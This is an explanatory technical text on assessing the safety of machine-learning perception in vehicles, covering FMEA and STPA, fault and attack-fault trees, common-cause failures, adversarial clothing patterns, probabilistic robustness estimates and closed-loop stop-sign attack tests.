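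In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied FMEA and STPA to a text-to-image system. They analysed how developers prepare its data, how they combine the model with content filters, and how a filmmaker uses the result. In that order, FMEA produced 22, 14 and 11 failure modes, and STPA produced 22, 16 and 9 unsafe control actions, a total of 47 for each method. The equal totals are weak evidence about the methods, because the same lead analyst did all six analyses, spent 10 to 12 hours on each and did not try to make every list exhaustive.

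STPA and FMEA differed more in which problems they found than in how many. STPA showed that one team might send its filtering requirements to another too late, and that the product team received no feedback from the filter on finished images. FMEA, which examined the filtering steps one by one, missed these gaps between teams. Rismani and colleagues suggest starting STPA earlier than FMEA because changing how the parts of a system interact is often harder than changing a part.

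The difference was smaller on a system closer to the invented car. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applied both methods to a collision-avoidance system with a radar and a camera, and concluded that they give similar results.

*A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) provides firmer numbers, though for conventional software. Participants who used STPA were on average 12 percent more effective than those who used FMEA and 21 percent more effective than those who used fault trees, but they took 22 and 28 minutes longer, respectively. This is an advantage for STPA, but it doesn't show that a team using it can do without the other methods.

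The results also depend on who does the analysis. Sharma and colleagues wrote twelve scenarios, found after three that the causes were repeating, and dropped the detailed ones, including those about faulty feedback. Another team might have kept them and found something new.

STPA also gives no probabilities, by design. *RL-STPA* (2026), an adaptation for systems that learn from rewards, describes STPA as a worst-case method. The analysis of the invented car therefore gives equal weight to the man looking for his keys and a forged speed signal. To rank the first scenario, the team has to measure how often it occurs. If a pedestrian were standing still in 1 encounter in 200, and the network flickered in the harmful pattern in 1 in 100 of those, the car would fail to brake in 1 encounter in 20,000 for this reason alone, 50 times as often as its brakes fail.

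## How are attacks and model errors put into a fault tree?

A fault tree is a diagram that shows which combinations of smaller events can cause one unwanted event. Safety engineers have used fault trees since the early 1960s. Unlike STPA, a fault tree can include probabilities, so an assessor can use the failure rates of the invented car's parts to calculate how often it will fail to brake. The calculation usually assumes that parts fail at random and independently, but attacks are not random, and a network may make its errors in the same situations in which the radar fails.

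### The tree for "no braking for a pedestrian"

At the top of the tree is the top event, the failure under study. Gates connect it to its causes. The event above an OR gate occurs if at least one of the events below it occurs, and the event above an AND gate occurs only if all of them do. At the bottom are the basic events, which the analyst does not break down further. The invented car has this tree:

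- No braking for a pedestrian (OR gate)
  - The brakes fail: 1 in 1,000,000
  - Neither channel detects the pedestrian (AND gate)
    - The camera channel misses: 1 in 100
    - The radar channel misses: 1 in 100

If the events are independent, the probability at an AND gate is the product of its input probabilities. At an OR gate with two inputs, it is their sum minus the probability that both occur, which is negligible here.

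no detection = 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

no braking ≈ 0.0001 + 0.000001 = 0.000101

The car therefore fails to brake in about 1.01 of every 10,000 encounters.

Engineers also use the tree to find cut sets, sets of basic events that together cause the top event. A cut set is minimal if removing any one event leaves a set that no longer causes the top event. Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis*, give the example of a person locked in during a fire, where the minimal cut set is a fire and a locked door. The car has two minimal cut sets. One contains only the brake failure, and the other contains a camera miss and a radar miss. A single-event set means that a part has no backup, so engineers usually look at such sets first. But this car's brakes are so reliable that the pair of misses accounts for 99 percent of the failures.

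### When the camera and the radar miss for the same reason

*Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2024) describes independence as the standard assumption of fault tree analysis. This assumption is doubtful for the two sensors, even though they work on different principles, because a parked van can hide a person from both until the last moment, and spray from a lorry might weaken both signals. Engineers call the failure of several parts for one shared reason a common-cause failure.

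Suppose 5 percent of camera misses have a cause that also makes the radar miss. In the other 95 percent, the radar misses at its usual rate of 1 in 100.

no detection = 0.01 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.000595

With the brakes included, the car fails in about 5.96 of every 10,000 encounters, nearly six times as often as before. The shared cause is now a minimal cut set by itself and accounts for 84 percent of the failures.

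Separate tests of the two sensors would hardly reveal this, because the camera still misses 1 pedestrian in 100 and the radar's miss rate rises only from 1 to about 1.05 in 100. The team has to test both sensors in the same encounters and count how often both miss. In 10,000 encounters, it should expect one joint miss if the sensors are independent and about six if they are not. A second camera network would probably be a worse backup than the radar, because networks trained on similar data tend to share weaknesses.

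The tree also has to show a shared cause as one event. In *Model-based Safety and Security Co-Analysis using Component Attack Fault Trees*, Grechi, de Oliveira and colleagues give the example of a controller with two processors and one power supply. They use component fault trees, in which each component has its own small tree and connections carry failures from one component to the next. The power supply appears once and feeds both processors. Suppose it fails on 1 trip in 1,000. An analyst who drew it as two independent events, one under each processor, would multiply their probabilities and estimate both processors losing power on 1 trip in a million.

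### Model errors as basic events

A basic event in a conventional fault tree is often a broken part with a known failure rate. This does not suit a neural network's missed detections. Zeller's Siemens case study, *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, therefore adds a type of event called a deficiency. A deficiency combines a weakness of the component with the condition that triggers it, for example, poor detection of rain capes combined with a person wearing one. Zeller calls the result a Component Fault and Deficiency Tree.

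The case study applies the method to the PANORover, a self-driving toy vehicle described in *PANORover* (Zeller, Kupriyanov and Beck, 2021). The vehicle has a camera network that detects pedestrians, distance sensors, and software that merges the two. It brakes by itself when it detects an obstacle, even if the driver commands otherwise by remote control. The hazards are a collision and an unintended stop. Engineers drew a fault tree for each component, working back from the actuators to the sensors, then examined the cut sets for combinations of failures and deficiencies that lacked a safeguard.

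Zeller reports that different experts can draw the trees for different components and that the cut sets show where safeguards are missing. According to the case study, the method can also show that all risks have been mitigated. This claim is too strong, because a cut set can contain only the deficiencies that somebody has thought of.

Zeller did not yet have a method for assigning probabilities to deficiencies and suggested Bayesian networks, which model how the probability of one event depends on others. For some deficiencies, the tests for distribution shift already provide a rough estimate. In the FMEA example, the camera has 100 misses in every 10,000 encounters, 16 of them in fog. The team can enter the fog misses as one basic event and the other 84 as a second, "all other camera misses", which it can divide as it learns more. Without the second event, the tree would give unexplained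 misses a probability of zero.

### An attack on the camera

Now suppose that a pedestrian wears a jacket with a printed pattern that makes the camera channel miss in 90 percent of encounters. The pattern does not affect the radar. (An attack on both sensors would need a different calculation.) With independent sensors, the failure rate given the attack is

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.000001 ≈ 0.009

or about 9 in 1,000 encounters. This is some 89 times the rate without an attack.

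If such attacks occur in 1 of every 10,000 encounters, the average rate over all encounters rises from 1.01 to about 1.02 in 10,000, an increase of less than 1 percent. An assessor who looked only at the average might ignore the jacket.

That would be a mistake, because the attacker determines how often attacks occur. If a shop sells the pattern and it turns up in 1 of every 100 encounters in some city, the average there rises to 1.9 in 10,000. Attackers can also repeat whatever works. Someone who wears the jacket every day has an even chance that at least one car will fail to brake in 77 encounters. In ordinary clothes, it would take about 6,900 encounters to reach the same chance.

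### Reporting and rating an attack

The simplest solution is to leave out the attack's frequency and report the risk conditional on the attack. The assessor would report that the car fails to brake in 1.01 of 10,000 ordinary encounters and in 90 of 10,000 with the jacket, and would list the distances and lighting in which testers measured the 90 percent. The ratio between the two rates, 89, is not enough on its own because it can fall when the car becomes less safe. Including the shared cause in the tree raises the rate with the jacket to about 95 in 10,000, but that is only 16 times the ordinary rate, which rises proportionally more.

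A conditional figure doesn't measure how likely anyone is to try the attack, so a team with twenty possible attacks still needs a way to rank them. But probabilities are hard to obtain. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling*, a 2013 survey, quotes Brooke and Paige, who wrote in an earlier paper that in computer security "it is difficult to assign useful probabilities to the events".

The team can instead rate how feasible each attack is. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) largely automates this for ML systems. The system's owner chooses a type of attacker, such as a customer or an employee, and answers questions about what that attacker could do. Each answer becomes a number from 0 to 1. For each attack, the tool multiplies the relevant numbers, takes the logarithm, and rescales the results so that the most feasible attack scores 1 and the least feasible scores 0. It multiplies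 this feasibility score by the success rate that published studies report for similar attacks on similar models, then by an impact score, and converts the result to a risk score from 0 to 10.

If the jacket had a feasibility of 0.8, a success rate of 0.7 and an impact of 1, its score would be 5.6. The team could use this score to decide what to test first, but it could not put 0.56 into the fault tree as a probability, because the feasibility depends on which other attacks are on the list. Adding a more feasible attack could lower the jacket's score without making the jacket harder to print.

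Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six systems, including an email malware filter and a satellite communication system, none of which was a vehicle. Developers and researchers who work with the systems agreed with the rankings. Three specialists in adversarial machine learning jointly gave an average of 9 out of 10 for accuracy. They had already seen FRAME's output, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a matching list drawn up independently. A language model extracted the success rates from the published studies, and a manual check of 50 records gave an average accuracy of 0.8.

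Grechi and colleagues combine probabilities for hardware faults and feasibility ratings for attacks in one tree. The ratings follow the car industry's cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, and are based on the time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment an attack requires. In their example, a headlamp goes out at night because a control unit has failed or because someone has sent a false "off" signal through the car's diagnostic connector. The researchers have not yet tested the method with security experts. In the invented car, one cut set would read "printed pattern, high feasibility; radar miss, 1 in 100". The assessor can't multiply the two entries, but can see from them that an easy attack and one ordinary radar miss are enough to keep the car from braking.

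### Joining an attack tree to the fault tree

An attack tree has the same kinds of gate as a fault tree, but its top event is the attacker's goal and its lowest events are the steps needed to reach it. *Querying Fault and Attack Trees* (2024) describes one way to join the trees, which is to replace a basic event of the fault tree with the top of an attack tree. For the car, "the camera channel misses" would become an OR gate over an ordinary miss and a successful attack. Below the attack would be an AND gate over two steps, computing a pattern and getting a person to wear it.

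Fault trees and attack trees can treat an OR gate differently. Kolb and colleagues explain that a fault tree combines the probabilities of all the inputs, while an attack tree takes the highest, because the attacker picks the best option. Suppose the printed pattern works 90 percent of the time and a lamp that dazzles the camera works 60 percent of the time. If these were independent random events, the probability that at least one works would be 1 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 96 percent. An attacker who can use only one of them will choose the pattern, so the probability is 90 percent. The analyst therefore has to state which rule applies at each OR gate.

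Safety and security measures can also work against each other. A locked door keeps burglars out but can trap people in a fire. Kolb and colleagues compared 14 methods for analysing safety and security together and concluded that such interactions were still poorly understood and that none of the methods had introduced new constructs for modelling them. If the team tried to prevent needless braking by making the radar confirm every camera report, the car would have a similar conflict. The AND gate over the two misses would become an OR gate, and the jacket alone would keep the car from braking in 90 percent of encounters.

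Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg assigns probabilities only to faults and costs only to attack steps, then calculates an attacker's highest chance of success for each budget. In one example, a system shuts down if either of its two components is disabled. Disabling a component takes both a random fault, which has a probability of 0.5, and an attack that costs 10. An attacker who has to act before seeing any faults can spend 10 for a 50 percent chance of success or 20 for 75 percent. An attacker who can see the faults first attacks a single faulty component, if there is one, so he succeeds 75 percent of the time and never spends more than 10. His average cost is 7.5 because a quarter of the time neither component has a fault and he spends nothing.

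The maximum cost matters to an attacker with a fixed budget and one attempt, and the average cost matters to one who attacks many similar systems, such as cars of the same series. In the car example, the rate of 9 in 1,000 assumes that the attacker cannot tell when the radar will miss. If he has found a place where it always misses, perhaps because of a metal barrier, the same jacket succeeds in 90 percent of encounters there at no extra cost.

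### An automated toolchain and its user study

Large attack-fault trees are slow to draw by hand. *Bridging safety and security in complex systems* (Pekaric, Groner and colleagues, 2026) presents SAFT-GT, a toolchain that generates them, and tries it on a drone that must not fly into a person. A safety expert draws the fault tree and marks the events that an attacker could also cause, such as the loss of control messages. The toolchain then lists the software on the drone's control system, looks up known vulnerabilities in public databases, and generates attack trees from them. It attaches these trees at the marked events, using prepared fragments to fill in the steps between. Finally, it calculates the mean time until the top event.

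In the test, the toolchain searched about 272,400 database entries and found 77 relevant vulnerabilities. The hand-drawn tree grew from 33 nodes to 1,845. A full run took about 15 minutes, most of it spent searching the database and listing the software.

For each vulnerability, the toolchain uses a published score p that estimates how likely it is that someone will exploit it. It converts the score into a rate:

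λ = −ln(1 − p) / 30 days

With a score of 0.1, the mean time to a successful attack is 285 days. The 30-day period is questionable, because the paper elsewhere describes the score as covering the first 12 months after disclosure, which would make the mean time about twelve times as long. The score also covers exploitation anywhere in the world, and attackers may never target this drone.

Pekaric and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about combining random failures with deliberate attacks, and they recommend using the results only to compare configurations of the same system. Readers still need to check whether a change is an improvement, because the paper says that a falling value indicates a more secure state, but a shorter mean time to failure is worse. Comparisons can also mislead if attackers respond to a repair by switching to another vulnerability.

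Seven experts attended a two-hour workshop for the user study, with presentations, discussions and two surveys. All were researchers with at least three years' experience in safety modelling and between one and nine in security modelling. Six rated the approach as relevant or very relevant. One rated it as applicable overall and six were neutral, but they answered that survey before the presentation on combining the trees. Five were neutral when asked later about the relevance of the combined trees in practice. None of the experts used the toolchain themselves, so the study measures their impression of it and not whether it finds real dangers.

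One expert said he would be sceptical of the calculated figures because many successful attacks go unrecorded. This is a serious limitation for ML components, because a printed pattern that fools one carmaker's network is unlikely to be listed in a database of software vulnerabilities. Someone would have to add it to the tree by hand.

### From a target for the car to a target for the camera

Engineers can also run the calculation backwards. Suppose the car may fail to brake in at most 1 of 100,000 encounters. The brakes use up 1 in a million, which leaves 9 in a million for joint misses. If the sensors are independent and the radar misses 1 in 100, the camera's permitted miss rate is

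0.000009 / 0.01 = 0.0009

or 9 in 10,000. The camera currently misses 100 in 10,000, so it would have to improve about elevenfold, and the team would need separate statistical evidence that it had done so.

If 5 percent of camera misses share a cause with a radar miss, the limit is much stricter:

0.000009 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.00015

The camera's limit is then about 1.5 misses in 10,000. A better radar would hardly help, because the limit would be only 1.8 in 10,000 even if the radar missed only when the shared cause was present.

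This calculation also assumes that shared causes still account for 5 percent of camera misses as the camera improves. But retraining might remove only the misses whose causes don't affect the radar. The camera now misses 100 times per 10,000 encounters, and 5 of those misses have a cause shared with the radar. If those 5 remained, the car would fail 50 times as often as the target allows, even if retraining eliminated all the others. The team would have to address the shared cause directly, for example by making the car slow down beside parked vans.

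If the target also applies to people wearing the jacket, and the sensors fail independently, the pattern can succeed in at most 9 of 10,000 encounters. If it still succeeded in 90 percent of encounters, the radar could miss at most 1 pedestrian in 100,000, one-thousandth of its current miss rate.

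## Can robustness tests yield a probability of failure?

Under the fault tree, the invented car's camera may miss at most 9 pedestrians in 10,000 encounters if the sensors fail independently, but only about 1.5 if 5 percent of its misses share a cause with a radar miss. Robust accuracy and certificates cannot show whether the camera meets such a limit, because they don't account for how often each change occurs. An assessor can instead test the camera on a random sample of the encounters it will have in use. Some researchers also try to calculate the probability of failure from robustness tests, by measuring the error rate around many inputs and weighting each rate by how often such inputs occur.

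### Errors in use and errors near one input

The operational profile is a probability distribution over the inputs a system will meet in use. If Op(x) is the probability that the next input is x, then the probability that the model misclassifies the next random input, or pmi, is

pmi = Σ Op(x) · I(x)

The sum runs over all possible inputs, and I(x) is 1 if the model gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. (For continuous inputs, Op is a density and an integral replaces the sum.)

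Probabilistic robustness concerns the neighbourhood of a single input. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, defines it as the probability that the model's answer stays the same under a random change:

PR(x, γ) = P(f(x′) = f(x))

Here f is the model and x′ is a random variation of x, drawn from a stated distribution and no further than γ from x. Suppose a tester adds random noise to a photograph a million times and the network's answer changes 20 times. The probabilistic robustness at that photograph is then about 0.99998. The same photograph counts as a failure in a test of adversarial robustness, because one changed answer is enough.

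A network's answers can be stable but wrong. For example, a network that reports "no pedestrian" for every image has a probabilistic robustness of 1 but misses every pedestrian. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022) make this point in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, using a classifier that labels everything a dog. They therefore count how often the answer under random changes matches the true label, and only such a count can contribute to a pmi.

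### How long must the camera go without a miss?

If the camera's true miss rate is p, the chance that it gets through n independent encounters without a miss is (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below a limit p, the tester needs enough encounters that a camera at the limit would pass no more than 5 percent of the time:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

For the limit of 9 in 10,000, this gives about 3,300 encounters without a miss. The stricter limit, 1.51 in 10,000 before rounding, requires about 19,800. If each staged approach took five minutes, the first test would last about 280 hours and the second about 1,650.

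The rule holds only if the encounters are independent draws from the operational profile. Three thousand images of one man crossing one street count as a single encounter, and 3,300 encounters on dry afternoons don't support a claim about how the camera performs in November. The camera also has to be much better than the limit to have a fair chance of passing. A camera with a true miss rate of 4.5 in 10,000, half the limit, would miss at least one person and fail the first test 78 percent of the time. The tester can decide in advance to allow one miss, but the test then needs about 5,300 encounters. Retraining produces a new network, so the count restarts at zero.

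Very low failure rates require an impossible number of tests. To support a limit of one failure in a billion hours, a system would have to run for about three billion hours without failing, which would take one unit about 340,000 years. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA showed that engineers can't avoid this problem by combining several less reliable versions of the system. The combined rate is low only if the versions fail independently, and demonstrating that takes about as much testing as demonstrating the rate itself. The invented car has the same problem on a smaller scale. Testing the whole car directly against its limit of 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 encounters, and its camera needs only 3,300 because the calculation assumes that the radar fails independently.

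Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by asking what an assessor should believe after a successful test. If she began with no opinion and the system has run for 1,000 hours without failing, it has only about an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. She can be confident of a much longer period only if she had good reasons for confidence before the test. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that evidence such as a careful development process could provide reasons that strong.

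Dong and colleagues offer their estimate of pmi as one possible source of such prior evidence. Their method derives a target for the classifier from the dangers of the whole system, and estimates pmi from robustness tests so that engineers can compare the estimate with the target.

### From hazards to a target for the classifier

The main example is an underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and other equipment on the seabed. It must not miss an object it was sent to inspect, collide with anything, come too close to equipment, or fail to dock.

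The team applies HAZOP, the guide-word procedure from the chemical industry, to the data flows between the vehicle's software modules. One flow runs from the object detector to the path-planning module. The cause of a "wrong value", one of the guide words, in this flow is a misclassification. The consequences include erratic navigation, an unsafe distance to equipment and a collision. The team lists acoustic guidance, keeping a greater distance when the vehicle is uncertain, and a minimum reliability for the classifier on critical objects as mitigations. Mitigations can create new requirements, so the team repeats the analysis.

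A HAZOP table is awkward to turn into a fault tree because one deviation can have several causes and several consequences. Dong and colleagues first write out each path from a cause to a consequence as a chain of events. One chain starts with a misclassified object, passes through three intermediate events and ends with the loss of a safe distance. The cause becomes a basic event of the tree and the consequence becomes the top event. After adding the gates, analysts can work back from a tolerable probability for the top event to a target for the classifier, as in the calculation for the invented car's camera.

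Dong and colleagues suggest basing the tolerable probability on the record of the human divers and remote operators who do this work now. French railway law similarly requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. But Dong and colleagues found that hardly any data on divers' performance exist, and they urge the industry to collect some. The published example therefore never sets a numerical target for the classifier against which to compare the estimate from the second part.

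### Adding up small cells

The second part divides the space of possible inputs into small cells and adds up their error rates. Dong and colleagues explain it with a challenge set by Siemens Mobility, in which each input is a point in a unit square and belongs to one of two classes. The classes could stand for red and green traffic lights.

1. Divide the square into cells so small that all points in a cell should have the same true label. In the data, the smallest distance between points of different classes is about 0.004013, so the cells are 0.004 wide and there are 250 × 250 = 62,500 of them.
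2. Estimate how often inputs fall in each cell. Kernel density estimation puts a smooth bump on every data point and adds the bumps up. The height of the sum at the centre of a cell, multiplied by the cell's area, gives the cell's probability of use, Opᵢ.
3. Estimate each cell's error rate, λᵢ. The computer draws random points in the cell, with every position equally likely, and counts how often the model gives the wrong label.
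4. Multiply and add:

pmi = Σ Opᵢ · λᵢ

Suppose there were only three cells, with probabilities of use of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and error rates of 0, 1 and 20 percent. The pmi would be 0 + 0.3 + 2 = 2.3 percent, whereas the unweighted average of the error rates is 7 percent.

In the Siemens example, the estimated pmi is 0.4891 percent, and the model's error on test points was 1.80 percent. Dong and colleagues also tried the method on two other artificial datasets and on the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10, where they compared ordinary networks with networks trained on attacked images.

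| Model | Test error | Estimated pmi | Estimate ÷ test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens example | 1.80% | 0.49% | 0.27 |
| Artificial data, sparse | 8.00% | 0.83% | 0.10 |
| Artificial data, dense | 0.79% | 0.52% | 0.66 |
| MNIST, ordinary training | 2.35% | 0.047% | 0.02 |
| MNIST, attack training | 2.12% | 0.018% | 0.008 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8.54% | 31.5% | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10, attack training | 16.28% | 9.7% | 0.59 |

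### Why does the estimate differ from the test error?

The method assumes that the data are representative of operational use. If they are, the test points are random draws from the operational profile, and the test error already estimates the pmi without any cells. The method's estimate and the test error should then differ only by chance, but in the Siemens example the method's estimate is 3.7 times lower.

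Chance could explain this only if the test set was very small, and the paper doesn't give its size. With 1,000 test points, an error of 1.8 percent means 18 mistakes. A model with a pmi of 0.49 percent would make about 5, and would make at least 18 in fewer than one in 100,000 such tests. The smallest test set with an error that rounds to 1.80 percent has 111 points and 2 mistakes. The same model would make at least 2 mistakes on a set of that size about one time in ten.

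A more likely explanation is the way the method labels empty cells. Counting the errors in a cell requires the cell's true label. If the cell contains data points of one class, the method uses their label. If it contains points of both classes, the method cautiously sets the error rate to 100 percent. If it contains no data, the model classifies random points in the cell and the method treats the majority answer as the true label, so it checks the model against the model's own answers. With two classes, the measured error rate of an empty cell can therefore never exceed 50 percent, and it is zero if the model gets the whole cell wrong.

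Such cells arise whenever the model puts the border between the classes in the wrong place. Suppose that all points left of 0.5 are red, all points to the right are green, and every point is equally likely. The model puts the border at 0.509, so it misclassifies a strip 0.009 wide and its true pmi is 0.9 percent. In each row of cells, the strip covers two whole cells and a quarter of a third. If these cells are empty, the vote labels the two whole cells red, so they add no errors to the estimate. Only the quarter cell does, which makes the estimate 0.1 percent. If the model put the border at 0.609 instead, its true pmi would be 10.9 percent, but in a region without data the estimate would still be 0.1 percent.

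Dong and colleagues assume that the model does better than random guessing in every cell. They concede that this is a strong assumption if the model does very badly in some regions, and suggest paying people to label more cells in that case. But even an ordinary misplaced border is enough to break the assumption. The results on the artificial data fit this explanation. The gap is largest for the sparse dataset, about tenfold, and smallest for the dense one, though a sparse dataset may also have a less precise test error.

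Estimates for cells that do contain data can also be misleading. The method may take its labelled points from the training set, on which the Siemens model errs only 0.05 percent of the time. Smoothing also blurs the profile. The bumps in that example are 0.2 wide, or 50 cells, so the estimate is nearly the same for a cell that receives many inputs and a nearby one that receives few.

The stated uncertainty reflects none of this. For the Siemens example, the paper reports a mean of 0.004891, a variance of 0.000004 and an upper bound of 0.004899 at 97.5 percent confidence. Its formula for the bound is the mean plus 1.96 times the square root of the variance, which gives about 0.0088. The printed bound instead adds 1.96 times the listed variance, without taking the square root. The manuscript that Dong and colleagues deposited at the University of Liverpool has the same numbers. The column probably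 holds standard deviations under the wrong heading, because 0.000004 would be far too large a variance for a sum over 62,500 independent cells. The bound would then be correct, but it would cover only random sampling error. A reader who took it at face value would be almost certain that the pmi is below 0.5 percent, even though the model got 1.8 percent of its test points wrong.

### The same method on images

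Nobody can go through all the cells of an image space, because their number grows exponentially with the number of pixels. For images, Dong and colleagues train a second network to compress each picture into a few numbers, 8 for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, and estimate the density of the data in this smaller space. They then draw a random sample of pictures, measure the error rate λᵢ in a cell around each, and take a weighted average with the estimated densities as weights wᵢ:

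pmi ≈ Σ wᵢλᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Simple sampling can't measure a very low λᵢ. If one change in a billion causes an error, a computer would have to try billions of changes to find any that do. Multilevel splitting divides the search into stages. The computer draws random changes, keeps the tenth that bring the network closest to an error, and generates new changes that bring it at least as close. It repeats this until the changes cause errors. Each stage multiplies the estimated probability by about one tenth, so nine stages are enough to measure a probability of one in a billion.

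Weighting by density counts the profile twice if the images were collected in proportion to use, as the method assumes, because a random sample of them already contains more of the common kinds. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 images show daytime scenes and 100 show night scenes, that the daytime images are nine times as densely packed, and that the network misclassifies none of the daytime images and 10 percent of the night images. The true pmi is 1 percent, but the formula gives 10 / (900 × 9 + 100) = 0.12 percent. Equal weights would give the correct figure. Dong and colleagues also calculate an equal-weight average for comparison, and for the ordinary MNIST network it is higher than the test error, while the weighted figure is 50 times lower.

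The random changes explain much of the opposite result on CIFAR-10. Within each cell, every colour value can change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 steps in 255. Thousands of values change at random, so practically every picture drawn from the cell is grainy, with a typical change of about 15 steps per value. The 31.5 percent is therefore the ordinary network's error rate on grainy pictures, and it would be a probability of failure in use only if the camera produced such pictures.

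On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowers the estimated pmi from 31.5 to 9.7 percent but raises the test error from 8.5 to 16.3 percent. To choose the safer network, an assessor has to know how noisy the images will be on the road, and the method assumes that noise level.

### Two vehicles

The underwater vehicle is a simulation of a small commercial robot in a tank, with a detector trained to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and the docking cage. Dong and colleagues first removed all images that showed more than one object, because the method needs one label per image. This also removed cluttered scenes from the profile, and those may well be the hard ones. Attack training lowered the estimated pmi, but average precision on test images fell from 0.92 to 0.85.

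Dong and colleagues also tested a real wheeled robot that recognises five traffic signs. Attack training lowered its average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and its precision on the one-way sign from 0.99 to 0.52. The estimated pmi indicated that the training could make this robot less reliable, and they warn that a large loss of ordinary accuracy can outweigh a gain in robustness. The method has an advantage here over a robustness score alone, which would have missed the damage, although the test precision had already revealed it.

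In a third case, the method's estimate for a decision tree that predicts COVID-19 severity in patients with cancer agreed with the estimate from 100,000 simple random samples. This agreement supports the sampling procedure but can't show that the profile was right. No study in the paper compares an estimate with the errors a system later made in service.

For the invented car, the unit would also be wrong, because the limit of 9 in 10,000 applies to whole encounters, each of which contains dozens of images. Dong and colleagues count one input per object, the image in which it first becomes large enough to recognise, so that they can treat inputs as independent. They model only the classification of that image and leave location, timing and tracking to future work. The 3,300 staged encounters measure the right quantity, so the team would do better to spend its money on those. It could still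 sample random changes to the tested scenes to learn which scenes the camera passed only narrowly.

### Worst case or average?

Zhao, who also worked on the cell method, argues that worst-case robustness is a matter of security and probabilistic robustness a matter of safety. Unlike fog or vibration, an attacker searches for the worst input. Every practical system has some acceptable level of risk, so safety engineers need to know whether harmful changes are rare enough, not just whether one exists. Almost every large network has an adversarial input near almost every image, so requiring that none exist would fail almost all of these networks and wouldn't help engineers choose between them.

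This account is persuasive for weather and wear, but it is misleading if a safety team concludes that it can leave attacks to somebody else, because an attacker can make a rare input frequent. Suppose that one random jacket pattern in a trillion hides its wearer from the camera. A random pattern then has a 0.999999999999 probability of leaving the camera's answer unchanged, and a car would almost certainly never meet the harmful pattern by chance. But once somebody has found that pattern with a gradient search and printed it, its rarity among random patterns no longer protects anyone.

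Measurements by Dong and colleagues show how far apart the two quantities can be. On the ordinary MNIST network, random changes of up to 0.3 per pixel gave an estimated pmi of 0.047 percent, yet the attack DeepFool found errors at an average distance of about 0.2, well inside those cells. Adding randomly altered images to the training data can widen the gap. Zhao reports that it greatly improves probabilistic robustness but does little or nothing against attacks.

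Zhao therefore proposes a form of training that might improve both. Existing attack training searches for the change that raises the network's loss the most. The proposed training would instead search for the largest region in which every input causes an error, because removing that region reduces the share of harmful changes the most. Zhao gives the mathematical objective but no algorithm that solves it efficiently.

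Zhao reviewed the field in early 2025 and found little evidence from outside image classification. Of the 13 lines of work in the review, ten dealt only with image classifiers, and just two studied changes such as rotation instead of random noise. The field had no shared benchmark for comparing the estimates. Zhao also thought that how to get from a model's probabilistic robustness to a claim about a whole system was still an open research problem, and called for case studies that do this from end to end.

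An assessor who can't predict how often an attack will occur can still calculate how often it may occur before a claim fails. Suppose the camera's ordinary miss rate is down to 4.5 in 10,000, half its limit, and the printed jacket still works 90 percent of the time. If a is the share of encounters with the jacket, the camera stays within its limit as long as

(1 − a) × 0.00045 + a × 0.9 ≤ 0.0009

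This holds until the jacket appears in about 1 of every 2,000 encounters. The manufacturer can't test whether the jacket will become that common, but it can monitor whether shops are selling it.

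## Does fooling the model endanger the whole system?

A jacket that hides its wearer from a car's camera-based detector causes a collision only if the detector keeps missing the person until it is too late to brake, the radar misses the person too, and the driver fails to step in. Most attack studies count the images in which a detector errs, without checking whether a car would have hit anyone.

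### Between a wrong output and a collision

Driving software rarely acts on a single detection. A tracker links detections of the same object across images. It starts a track after the detector finds the object in H consecutive images and deletes the track only after R consecutive misses. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, list settings from existing software and research. Autoware.AI, an open-source driving system, uses H = 3 and R = 5, so five consecutive misses are enough to lose a pedestrian. A research tracker uses R = 40, so at 30 images a second an attacker has to hide the person for 1.3 seconds.

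The car's planning adds some safety margin. If it aims to stop 5 metres short of a pedestrian, then at 50 km/h it can start braking about a third of a second, or 11 images, late and still not hit her.

How much these safeguards help depends on what the car has already done. Testers therefore need closed-loop tests, in which the model's outputs control the system and so change its later inputs. A car that detects a pedestrian early slows down, so its camera takes more images over the same distance. It takes 54 over ten metres at 20 km/h, but only 22 at 50 km/h. A car that misses the pedestrian at first keeps its speed and has fewer chances to correct the error. Errors can also compound when a network steers the car, because a small steering error gives the camera an unusual view of the road, and the network is more likely to err on views that were rare in training.

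### Stop signs in a simulator

Wang and colleagues tested five pairings of a detector and a published attack meant to hide stop signs from it. They printed full-size signs, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often each detector missed the sign in each of nine distance ranges. Then they simulated a car with a tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving system and standard controllers, and deleted the sign from the detector's output at the measured rates. The car approached at 25, 30 and 35 mph, ten times at each speed.

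The attacks fooled the detectors about 45 percent of the time on average, but the car never crossed the stop line. The tracker was always tracking the sign before the car reached the last point where it could brake in time. At 30 mph, the car needs about 15 metres to stop. Under one of the attacks, the detector still found the sign in 90.4 percent of images taken from 15 to 20 metres away.

The 45 percent figure overstates what the attacks achieved, because it includes distances at which a detector can't detect even an unaltered sign. The attack on the YOLOv2 detector has a success rate of 71.2 percent, but the study's figures, averaged over distance in the same way, imply that YOLOv2 misses an unaltered sign 66.4 percent of the time.

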